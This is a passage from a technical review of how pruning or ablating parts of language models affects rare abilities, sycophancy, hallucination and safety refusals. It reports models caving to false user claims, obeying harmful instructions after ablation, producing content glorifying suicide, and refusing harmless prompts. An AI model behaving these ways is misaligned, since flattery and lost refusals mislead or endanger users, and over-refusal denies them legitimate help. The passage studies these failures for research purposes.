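*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that training can produce such arrangements. Its networks compressed a list of features $x$ into a shorter list $h = Wx$ and tried to reconstruct it as $\text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When a network had only two numbers to store five features, and every feature was always present, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs, with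 the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

For a version without the ReLU, they write the loss as roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

where $W_i$ is the pattern for feature $i$ and $I_i$ is its importance. The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum rises as their patterns overlap. The ReLU makes much of that overlap free when features are rarely present together, because it cuts off negative interference.

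Features that never occurred together had opposite patterns, while features that always occurred together had perpendicular patterns where there was room. If language models do the same, a behavior chosen for removal will tend to share neurons with abilities that appear in very different texts. Testing on topics close to the removed behavior would miss those abilities.

Rare features also got less space. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features rarer than the others, the other four moved closer to it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the network stopped representing it.

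In another experiment, ten features had to pass through five neurons. When features were present at least half the time, each neuron handled one feature and the network ignored the other five features. When features were present 4% of the time or less, each one corresponded to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four of them. If each feature had its own pair, deleting one neuron would therefore damage four features.

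*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that rare features are natural candidates for superposition, while frequent or safety-critical features may need cleaner directions. This seems right for frequent features. But training gives a feature its own direction only if doing so lowers the training loss, so a safety-critical feature that seldom matters in training may not get one.

Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear which of these results carry over to real networks. A network's size alone could make the damage milder. If a feature is spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, deleting ten of them weakens it by about 1%. In a large model with superposition, a small removal may therefore weaken many features slightly, and eliminate an ability only if it was already weak or depended mostly on the deleted neurons.

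### How averages undervalue rare uses

Most selection methods score a component by the average effect of removing it. Suppose that removing one weight raises the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 and has no effect on the rest. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and an increase of 5 nats makes the correct token about 148 times less likely.) The average effect is 5/10,000, or 0.0005 nats. Removing another weight raises the loss on every token by 0.001 nats, which makes each correct token 0.1% less likely. This second weight scores twice as high, although nobody would notice its removal on any particular token, so the method would remove the first weight before it. Averaging can thus lead a method to choose removals that cause rare damage, in addition to hiding that damage from a test, as described earlier.

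The order of operations can make this worse. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, define the score of a group of weights $g$ as

$$s_g = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\,[\,L(\text{model}) - L(\text{model without } g)\,]\,\bigr|$$

They average the changes in loss before discarding the sign, so improvements can cancel regressions. If removing the rarely used weight also lowered the loss on all other tokens by 0.0005 nats, its score would be almost zero. In their sycophancy study, Shapira and colleagues discarded the sign before averaging, which prevents cancellation but still dilutes rare effects.

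One alternative is to square the effects, average the squares and take the square root. The rarely used weight then scores $\sqrt{25/10{,}000} = 0.05$ and the other still scores 0.001, so the ranking reverses. Another is to average only over the tokens that use a component. *RAZOR* (Song and Zheng, 2026) combines the two to prune experts. It also estimates how well the remaining experts, including the one the router would choose instead, can replace each expert's contribution.

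Removing the least used half of the experts from GLM-4.7-Flash cut its score on a 2026 mathematics competition from 31.7% to zero, so those experts were clearly important despite being rarely used. The researchers' own method for choosing which half to remove kept the score at 30.8%. The difference between the two methods was much smaller on a Qwen model, whose score fell from 76.3% to 68.8% when the least used experts were removed and to 75.0% with the researchers' method.

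These results don't show how much the squaring itself helped. On GLM-4.7-Flash, squaring kept predictions closer to the original model's than plain averaging did at all four pruning levels. On the Qwen model, squaring did worse than plain averaging once more than a quarter of the experts were removed. Averaging only over the tokens that use a component suits experts better than neurons or single weights, because a router records which tokens each expert handles, while a neuron can have a small effect on almost any token.

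### What a retain set leaves out

If an ability never appears in the sample, no way of averaging can protect it. At the rate OpenAI estimated, a random sample of 128 messages has only about a 6% chance of including any with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

Pruning methods often use samples of about that size. In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B. They used 128 passages to decide which weights to keep and varied only the source of the passages. The table shows the percentage of the original scores that each pruned model kept.

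| Source of the 128 passages | General | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 (general web text) | 60.7 | 0.4 | 14.5 |
| MetaMath (mathematics problems) | 46.2 | 19.9 | 52.2 |
| Equal mix of four kinds of text | 59.7 | 52.3 | 37.8 |

On two common-sense tests, average accuracy varied by only 2.85 points across these sources and one other. People often use language models for code, but code is scarce in general web text, and that scarcity was enough for the pruned model to lose its coding ability.

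The effect was much smaller when only 30% of the weights were removed. The model then kept 93.3% of its overall score with web text and 97.9% with the mix. The choice of text also mattered less with Wanda, which preserved at most 17% of the coding score whichever text was used. Like other compression results, these percentages don't carry over to targeted removals, but they show that a sample can lack an ability even when everyone who uses the model is familiar with it. The equal mix also covers only the four kinds of text that Xu and colleagues chose.

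*GPrune-LLM* (2026) tries to reduce this dependence by also ranking neurons on a second set of texts and checking whether their importance is stable across both. This can identify neurons that matter for only one set, but it can't reveal a use that appears in neither.

A removal can also improve the score researchers are watching. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) reports that ablating a few well-chosen heads can significantly improve a given task without further training. In a simplified model, it attributes this partly to conflict between tasks. It also cites earlier work in which pruning heads from multilingual models improved performance in a chosen language. If those heads were useful for other languages, pruning them made performance in those languages worse, and a retain set in the chosen language would show only the improvement.

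### Is a skill stored in one place?

Skills seem to be only partly separate within a network, so removing one can damage others. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* provides some evidence of separation: removing five heads did far more damage to school mathematics than to general performance. But the same study also found "universal heads", whose removal severely damages many tasks at once, and it describes the task-specific heads as necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

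Michaud and colleagues found skills harder to separate. They trained small networks on strings of bits, in which six control bits selected which groups of the other bits to use. The network had to determine whether the selected groups together contained an odd or even number of ones. One task used the first three groups and another used the last three. The team deleted the neurons that mattered least for the first task, for as long as brief retraining could still restore performance on that task. The retraining was too short to teach a task from scratch, so any recovery meant that part of the original mechanism had survived. Retraining often partly restored the second task too, even though the deletions were supposed to leave only the neurons needed for the first.

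The amount of overlap depended heavily on the random numbers used to start training. In some networks, the same procedure completely removed the ability to do the second task. Removing a component from one model without damaging other abilities is therefore weak evidence that the same procedure would spare them in another model, even one trained on the same data.

Michaud and colleagues also pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialize it in Python code. After moderate retraining on Python, models that had lost randomly chosen components did as well as models that had lost the components with the lowest scores for Python. They see this as a sign that the model has no separate Python and non-Python neurons, or at least none that they can identify with their scores. Retraining could also have erased an initial difference between the two sets of models. They didn't test any skill outside Python, so we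 can't tell from this experiment what else the models lost.

Rare tokens seem to depend on a few unusually influential neurons. Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Distributed Specialization*, ablated neurons in the last feed-forward layer of several GPT-2 and Pythia models one at a time. For rare tokens, about 1% of the neurons affected the loss much more than the trend across the other neurons would suggest. They found no such group for common tokens. They counted both increases and decreases in loss, so an influential neuron could help or hinder the prediction. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, concludes that rare tokens need these neurons in addition to those that suffice for common ones. Ordinary text consists mostly of common tokens, so an importance score averaged over it could easily undervalue the neurons that rare tokens need.

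Liu and colleagues also conclude that these neurons are scattered across the layer and don't form a distinct module, but their evidence for this is weaker. In all five models they tabulate, the influential neurons were more tightly grouped than random neurons, although the difference was statistically significant in only one.

Rare abilities may also be fragile before any components are removed, perhaps because they have fewer backups. To explain the losses it observed after pruning, *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (2026) suggests that medical image networks recognize common diseases through many redundant features and rare diseases through only a few. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work showing that weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small, affects rare tokens more than common ones, and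 that the overall training loss doesn't reveal this.

### Removing the directions that matter least on average

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test of these ideas in a language model. The researchers wanted to stop OLMo-2 7B, whose training text is public, from reproducing memorized passages. They removed the directions in its weights (patterns of change across a whole matrix) that had the least curvature.

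Curvature measures how sharply the loss rises when the weights change. Near a minimum of the loss, moving the weights a distance $\delta$ along a direction with curvature $\kappa$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12\kappa\delta^2$. A direction used across many texts keeps its curvature in the average, but one that matters only for a single memorized passage may have high curvature on that passage and almost none when averaged over millions of other tokens. Average curvature therefore underestimates the importance of rare uses, as other averaged importance scores do.

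To estimate it, the team ran about 20 million tokens through the model. For each weight matrix $W$, they recorded the inputs $a$ and the gradients $g$, which measure how the loss responds to changes in the matrix's output. They then calculated

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^{\top}] \qquad\qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^{\top}]$$

The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are the main patterns in the inputs, with eigenvalues $\mu_j$ that measure their strength. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are the output patterns that affect the loss, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. Each pair gives a direction in $W$ with an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$, and $C_{ij} = u_i^{\top} W v_j$ is the amount of that direction in $W$. The team kept the highest-curvature directions that together made up 60% of the total curvature, set every other $C_{ij}$ to zero, and rebuilt the matrix. They did this to two feed-forward matrices in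 each of layers 23, 24 and 25. They used memorized passages to choose the layers and the threshold, but not to rank the directions.

They compared this edit with BalancedSubnet, an earlier method that uses a target set of memorized text and a retain set of other text to learn which individual feed-forward weights to remove. All values in the table are percentages except perplexity.

| | Original | Flat directions removed | BalancedSubnet |
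|---|---|---|---|
| Training passages recited exactly | 99.9 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Historical quotations recited exactly | 99.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| TriviaQA (facts from memory) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| TriviaQA with the relevant article supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (27 reasoning tasks), average | 49.9 | 47.5 | 46.3 |
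| – counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| – order of adjectives | 77.2 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| – true-or-false logic | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| Perplexity | 19.04 | 22.84 | 23.59 |

Removing the flat directions nearly eliminated recitation of training passages and greatly reduced recitation of quotations, which the team hadn't used to tune the edit. Scores on logical reasoning were 95% to 106% of their original values, compared with 93% to 99% for questions with a source text supplied, 74% to 86% for facts recalled from memory, and 66% to 74% for mathematics.

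The losses seemed larger for rarer facts. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of factual relation. Accuracy on the most frequent ones, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, changed by at most a few points. Accuracy on the least frequent, such as a company's chief executive, fell by 78% of its original value. They describe the frequency ranking as rough. They took it from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data, and it reflects how that model represented each relation as well as how often the facts occurred.

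In one school mathematics problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both the original and the edited model worked out 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, in the same words. The original then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 260, while the edited model got 220. This is one selected example, but the benchmarks show a similar pattern. On MMLU-Pro, the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while the computer science score stayed at about 26%.

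The average BIG-Bench Hard score fell by only 2.4 points, which hid losses of 22.8 points on object counting and 17.6 on two-step arithmetic. Those two tasks account for about 60% of the average drop. Some of the gains that offset such losses may not be real improvements. In the team's example of a logic problem that the edit fixed, the edited model grouped the expression incorrectly and made a mistake evaluating part of it, but the two errors happened to give the right answer.

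However, the damage was partly visible in perplexity, which rose by 20%, or about 0.18 nats per token. That would have given anyone who saw it reason to look further. The increase was roughly eleven times the rise in loss on web text that Li and colleagues measured after cutting twelve connections in GPT-2, although the models and texts were different.

The edit was also far larger than most targeted removals. It removed the flattest directions that together make up 40% of the curvature, which must be at least 40% of all the directions in a matrix and are probably far more. The experiment shows which abilities depend on weights that look unimportant on average, but not that removing a thousand weights or a few heads would have the same effect.

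Rare use isn't the only possible explanation for the losses. Simple arithmetic is hardly a rare ability. Merullo and colleagues suggest that it may depend on narrowly used directions, but they acknowledge that flat (low-curvature) directions could instead contain precise and sophisticated mechanisms. Either explanation is a problem for editing methods that treat flat directions as safe to change. *CrispEdit* (2026), for example, confines its edits to these directions to preserve a model's existing abilities. Small changes there may well be safe, but Merullo and colleagues' results suggest that some abilities depend on these directions.

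The team didn't remove random directions as a control, but BalancedSubnet provides a partial one because it raised perplexity by a similar amount. It preserved 98% of the TriviaQA score and 90% of the GSM8K score, so an edit that disruptive doesn't always cause the heavy losses in facts and arithmetic. BalancedSubnet is also closer to an ordinary targeted removal, and it did its damage elsewhere, losing 18 points on adjective order and 18 on judging statements about sports. The edited model also often produced nonsense after a memorized passage, and sometimes after ordinary text. When asked to continue "The opposite of up is", it wrote "down", which a test that scored only the first word would have marked correct, and then repeated the word "measure".

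## What else changes when sycophancy or hallucination is removed?

Sycophancy is hard to remove cleanly because it resembles the desirable behavior of changing an answer when someone points out a real mistake. Shapira and colleagues treat both as in-context updating, in which a model revises its answer based on information it receives during a conversation. They pruned two models to reduce sycophancy and found that the models had also become less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. Standard benchmarks showed almost no sign of this.

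### How the pruning worked

The team used Behavior-Targeted Attribution and Pruning (B-TAP) to prune Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, choosing a separate set of weights to remove from each model. Orgad and others had earlier applied the method to harmful output.

To build the target set, the team took multiple-choice questions on science and common sense that both models answered correctly, then added pressure from a user. In half of the prompts the user endorsed a particular wrong option, and in the other half the user doubted the right one without suggesting another. The pressure came either with the question or after the model had answered. For each model, the team kept 512 prompts on which it gave in. The retain set also had 512 examples, half of them similar questions without pressure and half general instructions.

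The team then gave each weight the two scores described earlier, a pruning score that estimates how much removing it would suppress sycophantic responses and a protection score that estimates how much removing it would disturb ordinary ones. Within each weight matrix, they excluded from pruning the 0.005% of weights with the highest protection scores, roughly 350,000 weights across Llama. They ranked the remaining weights in each matrix by pruning score and converted the ranks to percentiles so that matrices with very different scores could be compared. Then they pooled the weights from all the matrices and set the 1,000 with the highest percentiles to zero at once.

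Because the method selects weights by percentile, each matrix loses weights roughly in proportion to its size. Each of Llama's large feed-forward matrices loses about eight weights and each of its smallest attention matrices loses about one, regardless of how much they contribute to sycophancy. So although the method can find an effective set of weights to remove, it can't show where in the network sycophancy arises.

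### Less sycophancy, similar benchmark scores

The first three rows of the table show how often each model gave in on questions outside the target set. The other rows show accuracy on general tests. All values are percentages.

| | Llama original | Llama pruned | Qwen original | Qwen pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave in to the phrasings used for pruning | 57.4 | 37.5 | 51.3 | 29.4 |
| Gave in to pushback after answering | 84.7 | 48.6 | 38.1 | 14.8 |
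| Gave in when the user offered a reason | 89.7 | 55.4 | 72.1 | 45.5 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 85.0 | 84.4 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| TriviaQA | 62.4 | 61.6 | 39.6 | 40.2 |
| MMLU | 57.0 | 57.7 | 67.9 | 64.3 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 64.0 | 64.6 | 40.9 | 37.2 |

Shapira and colleagues tested twelve combinations of question set and type of pressure, including one question set and several types of pressure not used to choose the weights. Sycophancy fell in all twelve, by 29% to 43% of its original rate in Llama and by 32% to 62% in Qwen, though much of it remained. A control using the same number of random weights, of similar size and from the same matrices, never changed a rate by more than half a point, so the choice of weights clearly mattered.

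The average score across all twelve general tests fell by 0.4 points in Llama and hardly changed in Qwen. Qwen's average included gains of 6 and 4 points on two tests with only 100 questions each. Without those two tests, it fell by about a point. Qwen's MMLU score fell by 3.6 points, compared with 0.4 for the random control, so the removal may have done some real damage. The drop on HumanEval+ was only six problems out of 164.

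The two small tests checked whether the models could still learn from their prompts at all. The team replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrary words such as "foo" and "bar", and the models had to infer what the words meant from a few examples. Llama's score on the easier test fell only from 90% to 88% after pruning, which is reassuring, but the rest of the evidence is weak. On the harder test, which had four categories, the original models scored only 42% and 35%, where guessing gives 25%.

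### Corrections count for less

Next, the team told the models that a reliable source (such as a professor, textbook, lookup tool or source with 90% accuracy) supported a particular answer. They measured how much this raised the log-odds of that answer, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the model's probability for it. The last row of the table shows ordinary sycophancy.

| Claim | Llama original | Llama pruned | Qwen original | Qwen pruned |
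|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable source corrects a wrong answer | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |
| User corrects a wrong answer | 5.91 | 2.95 | 19.06 | 13.29 |
| Reliable source disputes a right answer | 6.49 | 3.88 | 24.97 | 15.91 |
| User disputes a right answer | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |

In Llama, pruning reduced the effect of a reliable correction by 53%, but it reduced the effect of a user's false claim, which it was meant to weaken, by only 35%. If the model initially gave a correct answer a probability of 1%, a reliable correction would raise that to 82% before pruning (a rise of 6.14 in log-odds) but to only 15% after pruning (a rise of 2.86). Pruning worked better in Qwen, where it reduced the effect of reliable corrections by 25% and the effect of users' false claims by 42%. Even after pruning, corrections shifted Qwen's log-odds so much that many would still have succeeded.

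Pruning changed answers as well as probabilities. Shapira and colleagues report that it reduced both helpful flips (corrections) and harmful ones in nearly every condition. The retain set contained no corrections, so the procedure had no basis for preserving them.

The team also tried instructing the models to be less agreeable. One instruction reduced Llama's rate of giving in from 57.4% to 21.8%, a better result than pruning achieved, but it also lowered the model's TriviaQA score by 25 points and its MMLU score by 21. Someone choosing between the two methods by benchmark scores would prefer pruning, because none of the benchmarks measures responsiveness to corrections.

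### The same link without pruning

Deference to users and deference to reliable sources also occur together in unpruned models. Shapira and colleagues gave four commercial models MMLU-Pro questions with a false claim attached and varied who made the claim. A claim from an expert or a reference work changed far more answers than the same claim from the user. When the user and a more credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. The models followed an unsupported claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, so the user has some special influence.

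In a wider comparison, the model had initially answered half of the questions wrong, and on those it was given a claim that supported the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a reliable source's position 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus looks much better on a test of sycophancy alone, but it also ignored most of the good advice and distinguished less between users and reliable sources.

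Differences between models could have another cause, such as their confidence in their first answers. The team therefore also compared each model with itself, with and without an intervention to reduce sycophancy. The interventions were two system prompts and, for the two open models, activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. Drops in deference to users correlated with drops in deference to reliable sources, at 0.87 among the commercial models and 0.90 among the open ones. The prompts mentioned only the user, yet the models also deferred less to reliable sources. If each combination of model and intervention counts once, these correlations come from eight and six pairs, so their exact values mean little.

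To test whether models agree with users to win their approval, the team told the models in some trials that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The false claim had about the same effect either way. This counts against the idea that the models were flattering a particular listener, but training on human approval could still have created a general habit of agreeing, regardless of who sees the answer.

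### Hallucination neurons and compliance

The "hallucination neurons" that Gao and colleagues found also seem to affect more than the behavior used to select them. To get clear examples, the team sampled ten answers to each trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that a model got right every time and 1,000 that it got wrong every time. They measured a neuron's contribution as the size of its output divided by the size of the whole layer's output. They then used a classifier to find neurons that contributed more during the words of a false answer than during a true answer or the surrounding text.

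Depending on the model, between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons were selected. The classifier using them detected made-up trivia answers with 70% to 84% accuracy, compared with 56% to 68% when it used the same number of random neurons. It generalized to other questions in most cases, but for Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than chance on questions about things that don't exist.

The team then scaled these neurons' activity by different factors in six models and measured four kinds of over-compliance: accepting a false premise in a question, following misleading text in the prompt, giving up a right answer when challenged, and obeying harmful instructions. All four tended to rise with the factor, with some irregularities. The average slope was about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If those are percentage points per unit of the factor, silencing the neurons would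 lower compliance by only two or three points on average. Gao and colleagues describe no control with randomly chosen neurons for this experiment, so it's hard to tell how much of the change depends on these particular neurons.

The test of misleading text raises the same problem as the sycophancy experiment. It uses part of the FaithEval benchmark, in which each question comes with a passage that contradicts common knowledge. The benchmark scores an answer as correct if it follows the passage. Gao and colleagues use this accuracy to measure over-compliance, so they count a lower score as an improvement. A lower score may be better when the passage is misinformation, but someone who gives a model a new company policy or a corrected address needs it to follow the text over what it learned in training.

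The paper's evidence on general ability is thin. The researchers chose how many neurons to select partly by checking that TriviaQA accuracy held up when the neurons were suppressed, so TriviaQA accuracy isn't an independent test. The main text reports no broader benchmark for the altered models and no test of whether they still accept justified corrections. The researchers acknowledge that simple suppression or amplification isn't enough and that reducing hallucination has to be balanced against helpfulness.

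### Twenty neurons in a small model

The most dramatic reduction in sycophancy comes from Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, who edited Qwen3.5-2B, a model with about 147,000 feed-forward neurons. They compared the model's activity on prompts with true and false premises and scored each neuron as

$$I_n = c_n \cdot \Delta a_n$$

where $\Delta a_n$ is the change in the neuron's activity between the two prompts and $c_n$ is how strongly its output favors "No" over "Yes" as the first word of the answer.

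They then asked 30 factual questions that the model answered correctly, and challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" and a wrong alternative. The intact model changed its answer on 11 of the 30 (36.7%). With the 20 highest-scoring neurons ablated, it changed none. Eleven differences in one direction and none in the other would happen by chance about once in a thousand trials, so the effect is real, but with only 30 questions, the true remaining rate could still be as high as 10%. In the larger Qwen3-4B, ablating 50 neurons reduced the rate from 60% to 16.7%.

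Removing the neurons made the model stand by its own answers but also made it agree with users' false statements, which is another form of sycophancy. On 200 prompts that contained a common misconception, the intact 2B model corrected the user 51.5% of the time, while the model with just ten of the neurons ablated never did.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the neurons make the model second-guess whatever claim it has just seen, so that it corrects the user but also abandons its own earlier answers. A simpler possibility is that removing the neurons may just make the model more likely to start with "Yes", since the team selected neurons that affect the choice between "Yes" and "No". Starting with "Yes" would mean keeping its answer after "Are you sure?" and agreeing with the user after "The capital of France is London, right?" A challenge such as "You got that wrong, didn't you?" would help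 separate the two explanations, because "Yes" would then mean abandoning the earlier answer.

Doubling the activity of the ten neurons had the opposite effect, raising the rate of corrections from 52% to 88%. But all 200 prompts contained false premises, so a model that had only become more likely to say "No" would also have scored well. The team report no test of whether the amplified model wrongly rejects true statements or gives in more often when challenged. They also don't report general benchmarks for the edited 2B model, or what the ablated version does when its first answer is wrong and the user is right.

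### First words and substance

Judging an answer by its opening words can overstate or understate the damage. When asked about London, the ablated 2B model began with "Yes, that is correct", then explained that London is the capital of the United Kingdom and that the capital of France is Paris. If the scoring of the 200 prompts relied on the opening words, the fall to zero overstates how much the model lost.

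Liu and colleagues found something similar with refusals. In Qwen3-4B, they ablated a different group of 50 neurons, about one in 7,000, chosen for their effect on whether the model begins by refusing a harmful request. This changed the form of the response to 80% of 520 such requests. The most common change, in 296 cases, was from "I'm unable to assist with that request" to a warning that the act is illegal and unethical, with no instructions for doing it. Only three responses counted as compliance, and all three included disclaimers. A test that searched for standard refusal phrases would have made the model look much less safe, even though most responses still withheld help.

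The finding that wording changed more than substance needs some qualification, because another 96 responses were "unclear" and some of these began to produce what the user had asked for. They included a story in response to a request that glorified suicide and an article titled "The Climate Change Myth". In a smaller test in the same paper, ablating the top 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance, which is hard to reconcile with the 3 out of 520 in the larger test. The smaller test's scoring used only the first 60 tokens and may have counted warnings as compliance, but the gap shows how much the result depends on the definition of compliance.

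For seven of the 17 prompts about suicide, the response changed in the opposite direction, from "I am unable to" to the firmer "I cannot". When the team repeated their search using only suicide-related prompts, two-thirds of the top 50 neurons were the same, but the most important neuron for refusals in general wasn't among the top 500. An average over all harmful requests could therefore miss a change that affects only requests about suicide.

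### Retuning instead of removing

In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a probe for sycophancy to select about 3% of the "neurons" in two Gemma-2 models. They retrained these on examples of a model politely disagreeing and froze everything else. They use "neuron" to mean a position in the input to a feed-forward layer, so their counts aren't comparable with the others here.

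The change in sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. In the 2-billion-weight model, the share of sycophantic choices fell from 91% to 50% on questions about language research and from 90% to 50% on philosophy, but rose from 50% to 80% on politics. In the 9-billion-weight model, it fell from 99% to 83% on language research and from 99% to 61% on philosophy, but rose from 74% to 86% on politics. Both models also scored worse on a test of agreeing with delusional statements. The paper's summary lists politics among the improvements, but its tables show that sycophancy on politics increased.

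A score of 50% is also ambiguous, because these tests offer a choice between a sycophantic and a neutral response, and a model whose answers no longer depended on the question would score 50% too. O'Brien and colleagues warn that training so few neurons can easily cause a model to forget other things, but they report no general benchmarks, which would help settle this. They also didn't test longer conversations or cases where a user's correction is justified.

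### One behavior or two?

Shapira and colleagues argue that sycophancy is ordinary updating in which an unsupported claim gets too much weight. If so, the loss of useful corrections is expected, because the pruning reduced the influence of claims in general, including corrections.

A further test repeated the selection using examples of models deferring to reliable sources, with no user opinions. The new set of 1,000 weights shared 39% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Llama and 30% in Qwen, while a set chosen for recalling trivia shared only about 1%. The overlap is far too large to be chance and suggests that the two behaviors use some of the same mechanisms. Some of the overlap could come from the format, since both sets were chosen using multiple-choice questions in which someone comments on an option, while the trivia questions were open-ended. But the filter should have protected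 weights needed for ordinary multiple-choice questions, so format probably isn't the whole explanation.

The overlap is also far from complete. When the team repeated the sycophancy selection with fresh examples, the new sets shared 85% of their weights in Llama and 70% in Qwen. By that standard, deferring to a user and deferring to a textbook are related but distinct behaviors. Other behaviors called sycophancy seem even less related, since pruning had no consistent effect on how warmly the models praised users' work or endorsed their personal decisions.

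The size of the shifts also matters, because a smaller response to a reliable source isn't always a loss. Suppose a source is right 90% of the time on four-option questions and its errors fall evenly on the other three options. By Bayes' rule, its support should raise the log-odds of an answer by

$$\ln\frac{0.9}{0.1/3} = \ln 27 \approx 3.3$$

The original Llama shifted by more than 6, so it overreacted even to good sources of this kind, and the pruned model's shifts of 2.86 and 3.88 are closer to the ideal. A textbook that is right 99% of the time warrants a shift of about 5.7, so the pruned model reacts too little to the best sources. It still reacts too much to a user who is right half the time, shifting by about 3 or more when only 1.1 is warranted. These comparisons are rough because the team averaged over sources of different quality and models' probabilities are often poorly calibrated.

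Llama most clearly lost the ability to tell good sources from weak ones. Before pruning, a false claim from a reliable source moved it 0.90 further than the same claim from a user. After pruning, the difference fell to 0.25 for false claims and disappeared for correct ones. Qwen kept most of the distinction. Its gap fell from 8.6 to 6.5 for false claims and from 5.8 to 5.4 for correct ones. The same procedure therefore made Llama less responsive to everyone and Qwen somewhat more selective.

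### Could a finer selection keep the corrections?

The obvious next step is to add justified corrections to the retain set, so that the filter protects the weights they depend on. Shapira and colleagues left them out to find out whether the two behaviors were connected, and didn't test a version that included them. Most of the weights in the two sets differ, so there should be room for improvement. But the shared weights may contribute most to sycophancy, in which case protecting them would leave more of it in place. Shapira and colleagues expect that separating the behaviors will require targeted training that changes how the model represents them.

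One experiment suggests a more selective intervention is possible. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, trained a probe on each attention head to predict whether a model would abandon a correct answer after the user said, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Instead of removing the most predictive heads, they steered them away from the pattern associated with giving in. Gemma-3-4B then abandoned 34.4% of its correct answers, down from 40.7%, and Llama-3.2-3B abandoned 25.0%, down from 51.7%.

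The paper doesn't report how steering affected useful corrections, but this can be calculated from its other figures. The number of right answers after the challenge equals the right answers the model kept plus the wrong answers it corrected. Assuming a test set of 164 questions, which fits the published percentages, the number of corrected answers rose from 19 to 29 in Gemma and fell only from 20 to 18 in Llama, while the number of right answers Llama abandoned fell from 44 to 21. Steering seems to have reduced harmful changes without greatly reducing helpful ones.

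The numbers are small, and steering the same kind of component in a random direction also reduced Llama's rate of giving in, to 42.7%, so part of the benefit isn't specific to the chosen direction. The benefit was also smaller on other question sets, including less than a point for Gemma on school science questions. More importantly, the user in this experiment expressed doubt but offered no evidence. A model that corrects itself after "are you sure?" is reconsidering what it already knows, rather than taking in something new as it would when accepting a textbook's answer. Genadi and colleagues found that the heads they steered attend mostly to the user's disagreement and the apology that often follows it. If a textbook's correction affects the answer through the same heads, steering them could weaken that effect, as pruning did, but the experiment didn't test this.

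## Do removals weaken refusals and other safety behaviors?

Pruning can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests while its benchmark scores hardly change, although some models show no loss and a few become safer. Regressions in safety behaviors are easy to miss because few ordinary prompts trigger these behaviors and capability benchmarks don't score them. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) adds that safety takes up a tiny share of training, so importance scores based on general text tend to be too low for the weights behind refusals and for other rarely used weights. This argument is plausible, but the measurements are more mixed than it implies.

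### Lost refusals, excess refusals and new wording

An edited model may answer harmful requests it used to refuse, refuse harmless requests it used to answer, or keep refusing in different words. A single safety score may not distinguish between these changes.

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four small models and then retrained them briefly. They tested refusals with 100 unsafe prompts and 100 harmless ones from XSTest, a benchmark for excessive caution, and combined the two refusal rates into one score:

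$$\text{balanced score} = \frac{r_{\text{unsafe}} + (1 - r_{\text{harmless}})}{2}$$

The intact Qwen model refused 97% of the unsafe prompts and 51% of the harmless ones, for a score of 0.73. One pruned and retrained version refused 50% and 6%, for a score of 0.72. The scores are almost equal, even though the intact model refused far too many harmless prompts and the edited one failed to refuse half of the unsafe ones. That version's retraining data included no safety examples.

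Before retraining, the four pruned models refused 29–51% of unsafe prompts, down from 66–97%. This loss was hardly hidden, because the same models had also lost nearly all their ability to do school mathematics or call outside programs. Models that damaged may fail to refuse because they can't write a coherent reply, and the team didn't judge whether their answers were harmful.

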